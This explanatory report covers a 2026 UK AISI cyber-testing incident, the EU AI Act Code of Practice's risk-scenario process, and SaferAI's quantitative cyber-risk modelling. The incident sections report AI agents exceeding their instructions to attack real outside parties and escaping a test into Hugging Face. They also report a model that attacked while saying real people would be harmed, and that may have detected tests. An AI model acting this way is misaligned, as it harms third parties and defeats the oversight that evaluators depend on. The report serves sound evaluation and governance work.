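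On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers from a test system. Staff began to read the agent's records within minutes, declared an incident, and stopped all the runs within an hour. They also cut off internal access to the most capable models. The activity had begun three days earlier, and AISI had nothing designed to monitor the test as it ran.

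### The assumption that had failed

UK AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The agents did not break out of their isolated environment, and none of its barriers failed. UK AISI had assumed that they would not use the access against outsiders, and had judged this risk acceptable with earlier models. It concedes that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

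AISI already used fine-grained controls on network access in all its evaluations except the cyber tests, in which it asked capable models to attack computers. It made this exception because tight controls make a cyber test less realistic, but these were also the tests in which a mistake could do the most damage to outsiders.

AISI's second assumption was that it did not need to tell the agents to leave real people alone, because developers had trained the models to behave well. It therefore gave no such instruction. In some runs, a setup error made matters worse by making the task appear impossible to solve within the intended limits. Researchers have good reason to think that models are more likely to break rules when a task is nearly impossible. But the error cannot fully explain the agents' behaviour, because some agents that had the correct instructions also went beyond them.

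AISI uses the safety method STPA to study other organisations' systems, and the method would have suited AISI's own systems too. An analyst using it would have asked when permission to use the internet becomes unsafe, and how soon staff would learn that an agent was misusing it. By July, that permission had become unsafe with newer models, and staff might have taken days to learn of any misuse.

The permission also had no review date. A governance protocol could have required AISI to reconsider it whenever a model first completed one of its cyber ranges. Models first completed one range in April 2026, three months before the incident, and a harder one in May. The rule would have required AISI to decide each time whether to keep the permission, though it might still have made the wrong decision.

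### Who was told and what changed

AISI published its report on 4 August, a week after the discovery. Before publishing, it informed GitHub, the software platform where much of the activity took place. The two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had dealt with. AISI also contacted other affected parties, began investigating with Anthropic and OpenAI, and started arranging an independent review by METR.

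The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised to make three changes before resuming them. First, staff would have to justify internet access each time, and the cyber ranges would have finer controls on what an agent could reach. Second, monitoring would run during each test and be able to block actions outside the test's scope. Third, designers would assume that a capable model might exceed its instructions. They would limit in advance what it could do and check that the intended route to a solution worked.

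On 1 October, UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that all three were in place and that most testing could resume. The National Cyber Security Centre had supported the work. Open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

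The third of these changes is the most important, because the other two depend on somebody knowing what to restrict or look for. UK AISI had previously relied partly on the model's good behaviour to protect the public. Its paper *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

Tighter controls make a model's failure on a test weaker evidence of inability, because a real attacker could use the internet freely and the model could not. AISI can reduce this problem by supplying the tools that an agent would otherwise download. It will have to guess which ones a capable agent would want, but that is still preferable to the problem it had in July.

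### What the later inquiry found

In August AISI could not tell how far the agent had understood that its targets were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) investigated this by recreating the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar but less marked results.

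The first finding is hard to interpret because the people in the recreated test really were simulated, so the model had reached a true conclusion for bad reasons. The second finding is more troubling because the model's answer conflicted with its conduct, which would be a conflict whether or not the surroundings were real.

Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that evaluators should treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Otherwise a tester could excuse the reasoning that led to the behaviour. That reasoning could also mislead anyone who monitors a model by reading its written thoughts.

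There is less agreement about whether the problem is getting better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but differ on why newer models behaved better. Their training may have improved, or they may have detected the test. Mythos 5.2's high rate of suspicion that it was being tested makes the second explanation hard to dismiss, but doesn't establish it. Not all newer models have improved, either. In September, UK AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

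### What remains undone

AISI described its October changes as a first phase and resumed most, but not all, of its testing. Its August plans also included an audit of past tests for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed. Such an audit can easily miss cases, as Anthropic's first search did. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had got into outside systems without permission. It then discovered that it had left out a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

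Those four cases had a different cause from AISI's. An outside partner had built the tests, and the models were supposed to have no internet access, but a setup error connected them. A rule that staff must justify internet access would not have prevented this, because nobody had decided to grant it. An institute also needs to check before and during each run that the models cannot reach the internet.

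AISI made another setup error, the one that gave models extra starting access on Zero Energy. Ideally, its promised checks on test design would have caught that first.

UK AISI can change its own procedures, but not those of the companies and contractors that run similar tests. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, which it published on 12 October 2026, warned that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that risks now appear earlier, during development. The institute offered to help the industry agree on better practices and said explicitly that it was not seeking to impose any.

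## Risk scenarios in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

Unlike Britain, the EU has made risk scenarios part of one way to comply with the law. Its AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*. These risks come from frontier capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread through the many products that rely on one model. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted as part of a Code of Practice, describes one way to meet this duty. A company that follows it must write risk scenarios, analyse them, and hold its model back if the risk is unacceptable.

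### Who has to comply

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would reach that threshold in about twelve days. The chairs of the drafting groups assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these duties. When the Commission published the Code, the chairs warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years, including many no longer among the most advanced. They suggested raising the threshold, taking capability into account, and giving companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

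The Code is voluntary and was published on 10 July 2025. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission confirms that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. By April 2026 the Commission's list had 28 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta was not on the list.

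A company that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties as one that does, but must show in some other way that it meets them. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report by the research organisation GovAI, notes that the Code still informs how the Commission assesses these alternatives.

Signing the Code gives less legal protection than some commentators suggest. A signatory has a recognised way to show that it complies with the law, but the AI Office can still conclude that it does not. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, says that only harmonised standards can create a presumption of compliance. Europe's standards bodies write these at the Commission's request, and the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. The briefing contradicts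 Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), which describes the Code itself as creating a "presumption of compliance".

### From a scenario to a release decision

Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, its own governance protocol, and then takes each new model through a fixed series of steps before release. It begins with a list of risks, and four of them are compulsory:

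- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** the model makes an attack or accident with such materials easier or more harmful.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps somebody distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

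The company must also look for other systemic risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights. Manipulation is probably the hardest of the four compulsory risks to measure, so a hypothetical election case is a good test of the process.

Under Measure 2.2, the company writes "appropriate" scenarios for each risk and decides how many to write and how detailed to make them. In this case, it writes one in which a small group rents access to the model three weeks before a close election. The group runs thousands of fake accounts that pose as local residents and hold private conversations with undecided voters. The social media platforms are slow to remove the accounts, some voters switch sides, and the result changes.

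The company next gathers evidence that does not depend on its own model. It can review research, search incident databases, interview experts and survey people who might be harmed. For the election scenario, it would want to know how quickly platforms have removed fake accounts in the past and how often human campaigners change voters' minds.

The company then evaluates the model with at least state-of-the-art methods, including open-ended tests that might reveal unexpected behaviour. Suppose 1,000 volunteers discuss a policy with the model and 30 of them change their minds, while a trained campaigner changes the minds of 40 out of another 1,000. Both groups know they are in a study, whereas the fake accounts in the scenario would deceive people about who they were talking to. No responsible company would test that deception on real voters.

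Measures 3.3 and 3.4 require the company to build a risk model from its scenarios and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. It may express the estimate in words, scores or numbers, although researchers have proposed a fully numerical method for duties of this kind. Suppose the group targets 500,000 voters, the platforms remove 80% of the accounts before they reach anyone, 20% of the voters they do reach join in a real conversation, and 3% of those switch sides:

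500,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.03 = 600 voters

If these voters all switch from one leading candidate to the other, they can overturn a lead of just under 1,200 votes. The company might record the risk as unlikely but high-impact. If the platforms removed only 40% of the accounts, 1,800 voters would switch, even though the model would be no more persuasive.

The company compares its findings with *systemic risk tiers*, the Code's term for thresholds that a company defines in its Framework. Measure 4.1 requires tiers for each of the four compulsory risks. The tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, and at least one must be a tier that the model has not reached. The company in the example might place its second tier at the level of a trained campaigner, or 4%.

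The model scored 3%, but with 1,000 volunteers the margin of error means the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.9% to 4.1%. The Code requires a safety margin to allow for uncertain tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail. A careful company would therefore treat this model as having reached the second tier.

The Code lets a company base its tiers on capability instead of risk, which is a weakness in the process. Touzet and colleagues objected to thresholds of this kind. The company has to estimate the harm, but its tiers need not refer to the estimate. In the example, slower removal of fake accounts triples the number of voters who switch, yet the model stays in the same tier. However, the company must justify how its tiers keep the risk acceptable, so the AI Office could ask what the company assumed about the platforms.

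Measure 4.2 allows the company to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary restrict, withhold or withdraw the model. Here it could limit how many accounts one customer can run, train the model to refuse to pose as a voter, and have testers try to get round both safeguards.

A company must normally send the AI Office a Model Report by the day it releases the model, explaining why it decided to release it and what would make that reasoning fail. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. A company acting in good faith may send a shorter report first and the full one up to 15 business days later, so the model can be in use for three weeks before the Office sees all the evidence.

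The company also has to decide in advance who is responsible for what. It can partly satisfy the Code by assigning risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or products. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis from October, adds a detailed checklist for dividing these responsibilities.

### Forecasting the next tier

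A signatory must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier reached by any of its existing models. It makes a separate estimate for each risk that has tiers and explains its assumptions and uncertainties. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, such as a 25% chance by the middle of 2027 and a 50% chance by the end of that year.

GO-Science and the OECD declined to give probabilities for whole futures. A company's forecast is much narrower, covering only its own models, and is useful because safeguards take time to build. If a company expects to pass a tier in nine months and its safeguards take a year to develop, they will be three months late even if work starts now.

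Companies may use forecasts they produce together. Pooling can cancel out some individual errors, but each company defines its own tiers, so one company's third tier may be another's second. Pooled forecasts would be more useful if they predicted something all the companies measure in the same way, such as the length of software tasks that models can complete. Each company could then work out what the shared forecast meant for its own tiers.

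Pooling does not correct errors that everyone shares. All four of the OECD's projections, for instance, underestimated progress in software. Companies also have a reason to favour late dates, because an early one invites questions about whether their safeguards will be ready. The AI Office receives every Framework without redactions, so it could compare past forecasts with what happened and see which companies are regularly surprised by their own models.

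### Monitoring after release

A company continues its assessment once people are using the model. It must gather information about how the model behaves and use its best efforts to collect evidence for its forecasts. It might analyse usage records while protecting privacy, offer rewards for reported faults or monitor public forums for signs of misuse. In the election example, it could look for hundreds of accounts giving the model almost identical instructions. If the company had released the model's weights, it could not see how people used the model on their own computers and would have to rely on outside reports.

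The AI Office discusses such problems with companies in the Signatory Taskforce. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the group held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026 and considered how information from real use could supplement pre-release tests.

The meeting also discussed *marginal-risk clauses* in some companies' Frameworks. These clauses allow a company to change its approach to safety if a competitor releases a highly capable model that may be unsafe. One argument for them is that if criminals can already use the competitor's model, withholding a similar one prevents little additional harm.

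But companies can use each release to excuse the next. If one company relaxes its safeguards because of a rival, a third can cite both, and the industry can end up at a level of risk that nobody judged acceptable at the start. The AI Office told signatories to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. Measure 4.2 makes no exception for competition, so a company that invokes a clause must still argue that the resulting risk is acceptable, which is harder than showing that a rival behaved worse.

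### Outside evaluators

The Code normally requires independent evaluators to test a model before release. These evaluators must not depend on the company for money, operations or management. According to the online encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can go without them if its model is similar in safety to one that has already complied, or if it cannot appoint anyone suitably qualified.

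The second exemption could reward a company that offers evaluators poor terms and then finds that nobody will accept them. Clear rules on who counts as qualified would make this harder. The AI Office held a workshop on the subject and published the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

After releasing a model, a company must give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. The company must not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* calls for fuller guidance and stronger legal protection for evaluators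 in future versions of the Code.

According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed more direct oversight by placing EU safety teams inside the companies' laboratories. The teams would see how a company makes decisions, not only what it chooses to report.

### Incident reports

If a model contributes to a serious incident, the company has to tell the AI Office, and where applicable national authorities, within a set time after learning that its model was involved.

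| Result of the incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The company must update the report at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The first report must already set out the chain of events that led to the harm, which is in effect a risk scenario that came true. The AI Office can check whether the company had written that scenario beforehand and, if so, which step the company had considered unlikely.

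The deadlines suit some of the four compulsory risks better than others. Election interference would probably fall into the last row of the table. A company that discovered the fake accounts ten days before the vote could send its first report after the polls had closed and still meet the deadline.

The OpenAI agents that escaped from a test in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, reportedly complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* refers to earlier coverage of a notification that OpenAI made to the EU under the Act. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI published its post before notifying the EU.

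### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The EU amended the Act in May 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which kept 2 August as the date on which the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. The regulation postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category. According to the European Parliament's briefing, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

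Euractiv reports that the Office's first requests for information, in August, went to some developers of the most advanced models and asked three main things:

- how the companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model
- how much access they give outside evaluators and what they do with the resulting advice
- how they monitor a model's use after release

Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties. The Office also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing and opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The chairs had called for a dedicated whistleblower channel when the Code came out.

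If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue a second one and then fine it for not replying. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that received requests. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, citing Euronews, that both had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. The Commission was investigating how the companies' agents had got into outside organisations, and wanted to know how they contain and test their models.

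These cases also raised a legal question that the Code cannot settle. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's authority, but *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may apply even to models that a company never releases.

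Signatories have promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development, but a voluntary code cannot extend the law. If the lawyers are right, the Act has a serious gap, because loss of control is one of the four risks that signatories must assess, and a model that escapes during a test can do harm before the company has decided whether to release it.

Staff numbers limit what the Office can check. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts its evaluation unit at 36 people. The Code's chairs had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit alone. They had also worried that nobody at the Office was assigned to follow frontier developments, and proposed a foresight unit of technical experts. Without such experts, the Office can collect companies' forecasts but will struggle to judge whether they are reasonable or just suit the companies.

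### Keeping the rules up to date

Companies must normally update the Model Reports for their most capable models at least every six months, and review their Frameworks at least once a year. The chairs proposed regular reviews of the Code itself, such as every two years. METR's latest estimate is that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months. The table shows how much that length would grow between reviews if this rate continued.

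| Document | Time between reviews | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| Model Report | 6 months | 3 times |
| Framework | 12 months | 10 times |
| Code of Practice | 24 months, as the chairs proposed | about 100 times |

Companies must act sooner if something important changes. For example, a serious incident can require a company to review its Framework or update a Model Report. The chairs wanted to allow emergency changes to the Code in very rare cases, with guidance from the AI Office between regular updates. A two-year cycle could work for a text that mostly describes a procedure and leaves the numbers to documents that companies revise more often, though it would be too slow for a list of test scores.

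### The dispute over who sets the tiers

This division of labour lets each company write its own scenarios and set its own thresholds. Two companies could get the same 3% result in the persuasion test, but one might have set a tier at 2% and the other at 5%. Only the first would have to add the safeguards it had promised for that tier.

The Code limits this freedom mainly by requiring tiers to be "appropriate". A company can meet that standard by following best practice, which the Code defines as what providers of such models accept as best. The companies therefore help set the standard by which the AI Office judges them. The rules on updating a Framework also don't stop a company from moving a tier after seeing a model's results. The company would have to record the change and the reason in a log. The Office receives the full log, while the public gets at most a summary.

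Martino Lena finds that companies also have a less visible kind of discretion in how they score their tests. When OpenAI measured the capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, it counted a refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This is cautious, but another company could choose differently. Suppose a model completes 40 dangerous tasks out of 100, fails 30 and refuses 30. It scores 70% if refusals count as successes and 40% if they count as failures, so it would reach a tier set at 50% only under the first rule.

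GovAI found the same problem in tests for biological risks, where companies use different methods, baselines and report formats. An official who reads two such reports may not be able to tell which model is more dangerous.

Defenders of the present approach reply that fixed numbers would soon be out of date. The Act's own threshold of 10²⁵ operations supports their argument, since the Code's chairs doubted whether it would still identify the most advanced models in a few years. Tests also become outdated quickly, as the UK institute found when two models solved its hardest network on their first attempt. Martino Lena accepts this argument and does not want regulators to set fixed safety standards. She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points at which companies have to make a judgement that science cannot settle. Each company would then have to state what it chose at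 each point and why.

Such a list would make companies' choices easier to compare, but a company could explain a weak threshold clearly and still keep it. The AI Office could go further by writing one standard scenario for each of the four compulsory risks, prescribing how to report the results, and publishing default tiers that expire after twelve months. A company could depart from a default if it gave its reasons. This approach would require more technical staff than the Office has, and a badly chosen default could lead companies to prepare for the wrong danger.

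Refusals would be an easy place to start because companies already have their test transcripts. The Office could ask each company to report successes, failures and refusals separately, and then apply the same rule to all of them.

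## Putting probabilities on a risk scenario

A company that follows the EU's Code of Practice may describe a risk in words, scores or numbers. SaferAI, a nonprofit research group, argues for numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, December 2025) cites the Code's emphasis on systematic risk modelling and proposes a way to estimate how much harm AI adds to a particular scenario. A study published alongside it applies the method to cybercrime.

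The method is a proposal that no public body appears to have adopted, and the SaferAI team itself advises against using its exact results for decisions. Its closest link to a regulator is a contract with the EU's AI Office, which by February 2026 had hired a group that includes SaferAI to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. FAR.AI, which leads the group, promises the Office threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*), and another member, SecureBio (2026), is developing the biological tests. The consultancy Technopolis Group has a separate contract from the Office to build risk models for sociotechnical risks. The Office may end up with something like SaferAI's method, but hiring SaferAI does not mean it has adopted the method.

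### The six steps

1. Analysts choose the scenarios. They list types of attacker, target and attack, combine them, and keep the combinations that are realistic and important. For cyberattacks, the team's lists gave 560 combinations, of which it modelled nine.
2. They split each scenario into quantities that an expert can estimate: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does.
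3. They estimate these quantities for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. This is the baseline.
4. They choose a measurable sign of AI capability for each quantity. So far this has always been a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks.
5. Experts estimate how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. A computer combines the estimates into a range for the yearly harm.

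The sixth step uses *Monte Carlo simulation*. Experts give a best guess and a range for each quantity. A computer picks a random value from each range, favouring likelier values, and multiplies the values. It repeats this many thousands of times, so analysts can see, for example, what loss was exceeded in only 5% of the runs.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A gang attacks British firms 50 times a year. To succeed, it must break into the network, reach the important files, and lock them before anyone notices. Each success costs the victim £2 million.

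yearly loss = attempts × chance of step 1 × chance of step 2 × chance of step 3 × loss per success

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Break in | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Reach the files | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Lock the files | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| All three steps | 0.08 | 0.252 |
| Successful attacks a year | 4 | 12.6 |
| Yearly loss | £8 million | £25.2 million |

The loss more than triples, although AI no more than doubles the chance of any one step. The third step contributes most, accounting for 60% of the increase on the logarithmic scale that the SaferAI team uses to divide it up, while the first accounts for only 10%. If firms bought a defence that brought the third step back to 0.2, the loss would fall to £12.6 million, so the defence would be worth up to £12.6 million a year. A capability threshold cannot provide that figure, because it shows only that the model has become better at locking files.

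### Nine cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine attacks and measures the harm in dollars.

| Attacker | Attacks modelled |
|---|---|
| An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Diverting a firm's invoice payments |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Stealing data and demanding money; stealing passwords to sell to other criminals |
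| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Flooding a company's systems with traffic; ransomware against a small firm; ransomware against a large firm |
| A leading state-backed hacking group | Cutting off power from a mid-sized electricity company; the same for a large one |
| The top cyber unit of a leading state | Stealing weapons designs from a defence contractor |

The AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. This is weak evidence about cybercrime as a whole, because the team kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to help the attacker.

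The most detailed model covers ransomware against a small firm. Criminals get in through a flaw in a public website or device, copy the firm's data, lock its computers and demand money. For the baseline, Murray and colleagues assume ten gangs that each attack 200 firms a year. The hardest technical step, running the gang's own programs on the victim's machines, succeeds half the time, but only 6.4% of attacks get through all nine uncertain steps. A successful attack costs about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery rather than ransom, since only about 30% of victims pay.

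10 gangs × 200 attacks × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The inputs come from security companies, police, government agencies and news reports, which often disagree. One company's figure for the average ransom payment was about four times another's. The team therefore checked whether the total made sense. It implies that each gang member earns roughly $150,000 a year after costs, which is believable. This check can catch an estimate wrong by a factor of ten, but probably not one wrong by a factor of two.

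The team also tested whether its expert reviewers would notice errors. It falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one model, invented reasons for them, and warned the reviewer that the model might contain false values. The reviewer objected to all three, and Murray and colleagues conclude that the process works. But the objections were mild. The team had raised one probability from 50% to 85%, and the reviewer called it "probably a little high" and suggested about 60%. A reviewer who hadn't been warned might have accepted it.

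### From test scores to probabilities

The study uses two benchmarks. Cybench contains hacking puzzles, and BountyBench contains real software flaws that people had reported for a reward. The team ranked the tasks in each by difficulty and chose a few as markers. For each marker, experts imagined a model that could reliably solve that task and everything easier, but usually failed at anything harder. They then estimated, for instance, how often a gang with this model would manage to break into a small firm.

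The ransomware model used a laborious form of expert elicitation. It had ten quantities to estimate at five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to make 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, a level of confidence in that range, and a written reason. The experts then discussed their answers online, led by experienced forecasters, and made all the estimates again, without having to agree. Nine of the 43 specialists the team approached took part.

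The team could not repeat that for nine scenarios, so it also used simulated experts. It had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five characters, such as a malware analyst and a network defender. One human specialist then checked the answers for implausible values. Both human and simulated experts gave estimates for the small-firm ransomware model, but the other eight scenarios rely on simulated experts to estimate the effect of AI.

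The connection between a benchmark and a crime can be very loose. Neither benchmark tests negotiation, so the team used Cybench's puzzles, some of which involve encryption, to estimate how often victims would pay. Several experts found this hard, pointing out that a model can now be excellent at coding without being much better at persuasion.

Real models also do not solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result the team knew of came from an OpenAI system that had solved the 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st easiest of 47 tasks. The team added these ranks to get 113. It then added up the ranks from the easiest task for as long as the total stayed below 113, which took it to the 14th task (1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105). The risk model therefore treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. This credits the system with tasks it had failed and ignores the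 three hardest ones it had solved.

For ransomware against small firms, the simulated experts' estimates gave these yearly losses:

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A model that solves every benchmark task | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The most likely loss with the AI of late 2025 is almost the same as the $102 million baseline, but the average loss is higher because AI makes very large losses more likely, so the team compares averages. The second row may now be the better guide, because models have become much better at hacking. Two of them took over the research section of AISI's simulated Zero Energy network, although nobody responded to the attack.

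In two scenarios, ransomware against large firms and state espionage, the expected loss fell when attackers used the AI of late 2025. The simulated experts argued that unreliable AI could mislead skilled attackers. But part of the fall comes from the way the team calculates averages:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

In another invented example, the baseline for some quantity is most likely 5 but could be anything from 1 to 40, with an average of about 10. A simulated expert predicts that AI will raise the most likely value to 6, but gives a range of only 4 to 8. The average is now 6, so the modelled average falls by about 40% even though the expert predicted an increase. Murray and colleagues noticed this pattern in their results. They could reduce it by having the same experts estimate both the baseline and the effect of AI.

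### Where the experts disagreed

The human experts disagreed much more about numbers of attackers and sizes of losses than about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. Their estimates of the number of attackers also differed because some experts thought AI would allow new gangs to enter the business. Others replied that technical skill was not the main obstacle, because a newcomer first has to be accepted by an established ransomware operation. One such operation, LockBit, had asked for a deposit of one bitcoin.

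Some answers looked like mistakes. One expert gave a value with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of people's on average, but their estimates of numbers and losses were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so people's estimates of how much AI increased the total loss could be more than ten times as high. If the other eight scenarios have the same gap, their results are much too low. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than people did, but this agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because one model simulated all five and they share its errors.

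The team answers critics of its numbers by saying that published figures help specialists find exactly where they disagree. The dispute over new gangs supports this, because police who have studied ransomware groups could help settle it but could contribute little to a general argument about whether the risk is "significant".

An institute could more simply ask experts to estimate the yearly loss directly. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often have a good sense of an overall outcome, and that splitting the estimate into steps can leave out routes they would otherwise have allowed for. They still prefer to split it, because narrow questions are easier to answer and show which step a defence should target. An institute could use both methods with the same experts, and a large gap between the two totals would suggest that the model had left something out.

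### Steps that succeed or fail together

Multiplying probabilities can go badly wrong when the steps have a common cause. Suppose an attack has two steps, and each has a chance of success of either 0.1 or 0.9, with both values equally likely. The average for each step is 0.5. If the two chances vary separately, the expected chance of completing both steps is:

0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

Now suppose they vary together, because some firms neglect all their defences and others maintain all of them. Half of the targets are easy at both steps and half are hard at both:

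(0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.41

An analyst who wrongly assumed independence would understate the danger by more than a third, and the error grows with the number of steps. With nine steps of this kind, the chance is 0.2% if the steps vary separately and 19%, almost a hundred times higher, if they vary together. Few real attacks would vary this much, but assuming independence would still understate the danger whenever weaknesses tend to occur together.

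The SaferAI method partly addresses this problem by having experts estimate each step on the assumption that the previous one has succeeded. In the two-step example, an expert who did this correctly would give 0.5 for the first step and 0.82 for the second, because a gang that has got through the first step is probably attacking a careless firm. The product is 0.41, the correct probability. However, experts must make this difficult adjustment for every step, and some of the nine had trouble with easier parts of the task.

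Each round of the simulation takes all its values from the same expert, so a pessimist's estimates stay together, but it draws each value independently from that expert's ranges. If AI is better at hacking than the expert thought, it will probably be better at several steps at once. The simulation will then produce too few rounds in which every step goes well for the attacker, making the 95th percentile too low. Statisticians can link such ranges with functions called copulas. The SaferAI team left these out for simplicity, and using them would also have required estimating the strength of each link.

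The simulation also leaves out the effect of success on the number of attackers. Crime that pays better should attract more criminals. In the worked example, AI triples the gang's success rate. If this led to 100 attempts a year instead of 50, the loss would be £50.4 million instead of £25.2 million. Experts can allow for this when they estimate the number of attackers, but the calculation doesn't require it.

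### Defenders who adapt and attacks that nobody modelled

The cyber models keep defences fixed, although defenders respond to losses too. Murray and colleagues argue that attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders, and that others can add defences to the models later. Their argument is reasonable for a forecast of a few months, since many small firms are slow to install even ordinary security updates, but it is less convincing over several years. If firms in the worked example responded by bringing the probability of the second step back to 0.5, the loss with AI would be £18 million.

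The risk models also assume that criminals can use all of the AI's capabilities. The team assumed this because determined users could still get round the safeguards of the best AI models. It suggests adding the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access as a further factor once safeguards improve. A developer would need this factor to show how much harm its safeguards prevent.

New kinds of attack are harder to model. The team measures AI's effect as a change from a baseline, but an attack that has never happened has a baseline of zero, and multiplying zero still gives zero. The choice of scenarios also favours attacks that have been common in the past. Murray and colleagues mention that an AI agent could be the attacker, but argue that such new scenarios will probably make up a small part of the risk over the next twelve months. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging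 Face during a test. The argument may still be right about financial losses, because ordinary ransomware causes them every day. But the incident fits none of the nine models, and a government that relied only on those models would have been looking for human criminals.

Experts who estimate an average loss tend to give rare disasters too little weight. Most ransomware attacks on small firms do limited damage, but one that spread through a widely used supplier could cost more than thousands of the others combined. The team recommends modelling such cases separately but has not yet done so.

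### How much precision the numbers can bear

Small errors multiply over a long chain of steps. If experts overstate the probability of each of nine steps by 10%, the final probability is 2.4 times too high (1.1⁹). For ransomware with the AI of late 2025, the top of the estimated range is about 200 times the bottom. A regulator with a limit of $500 million a year could not tell from this range alone whether the risk was acceptable.

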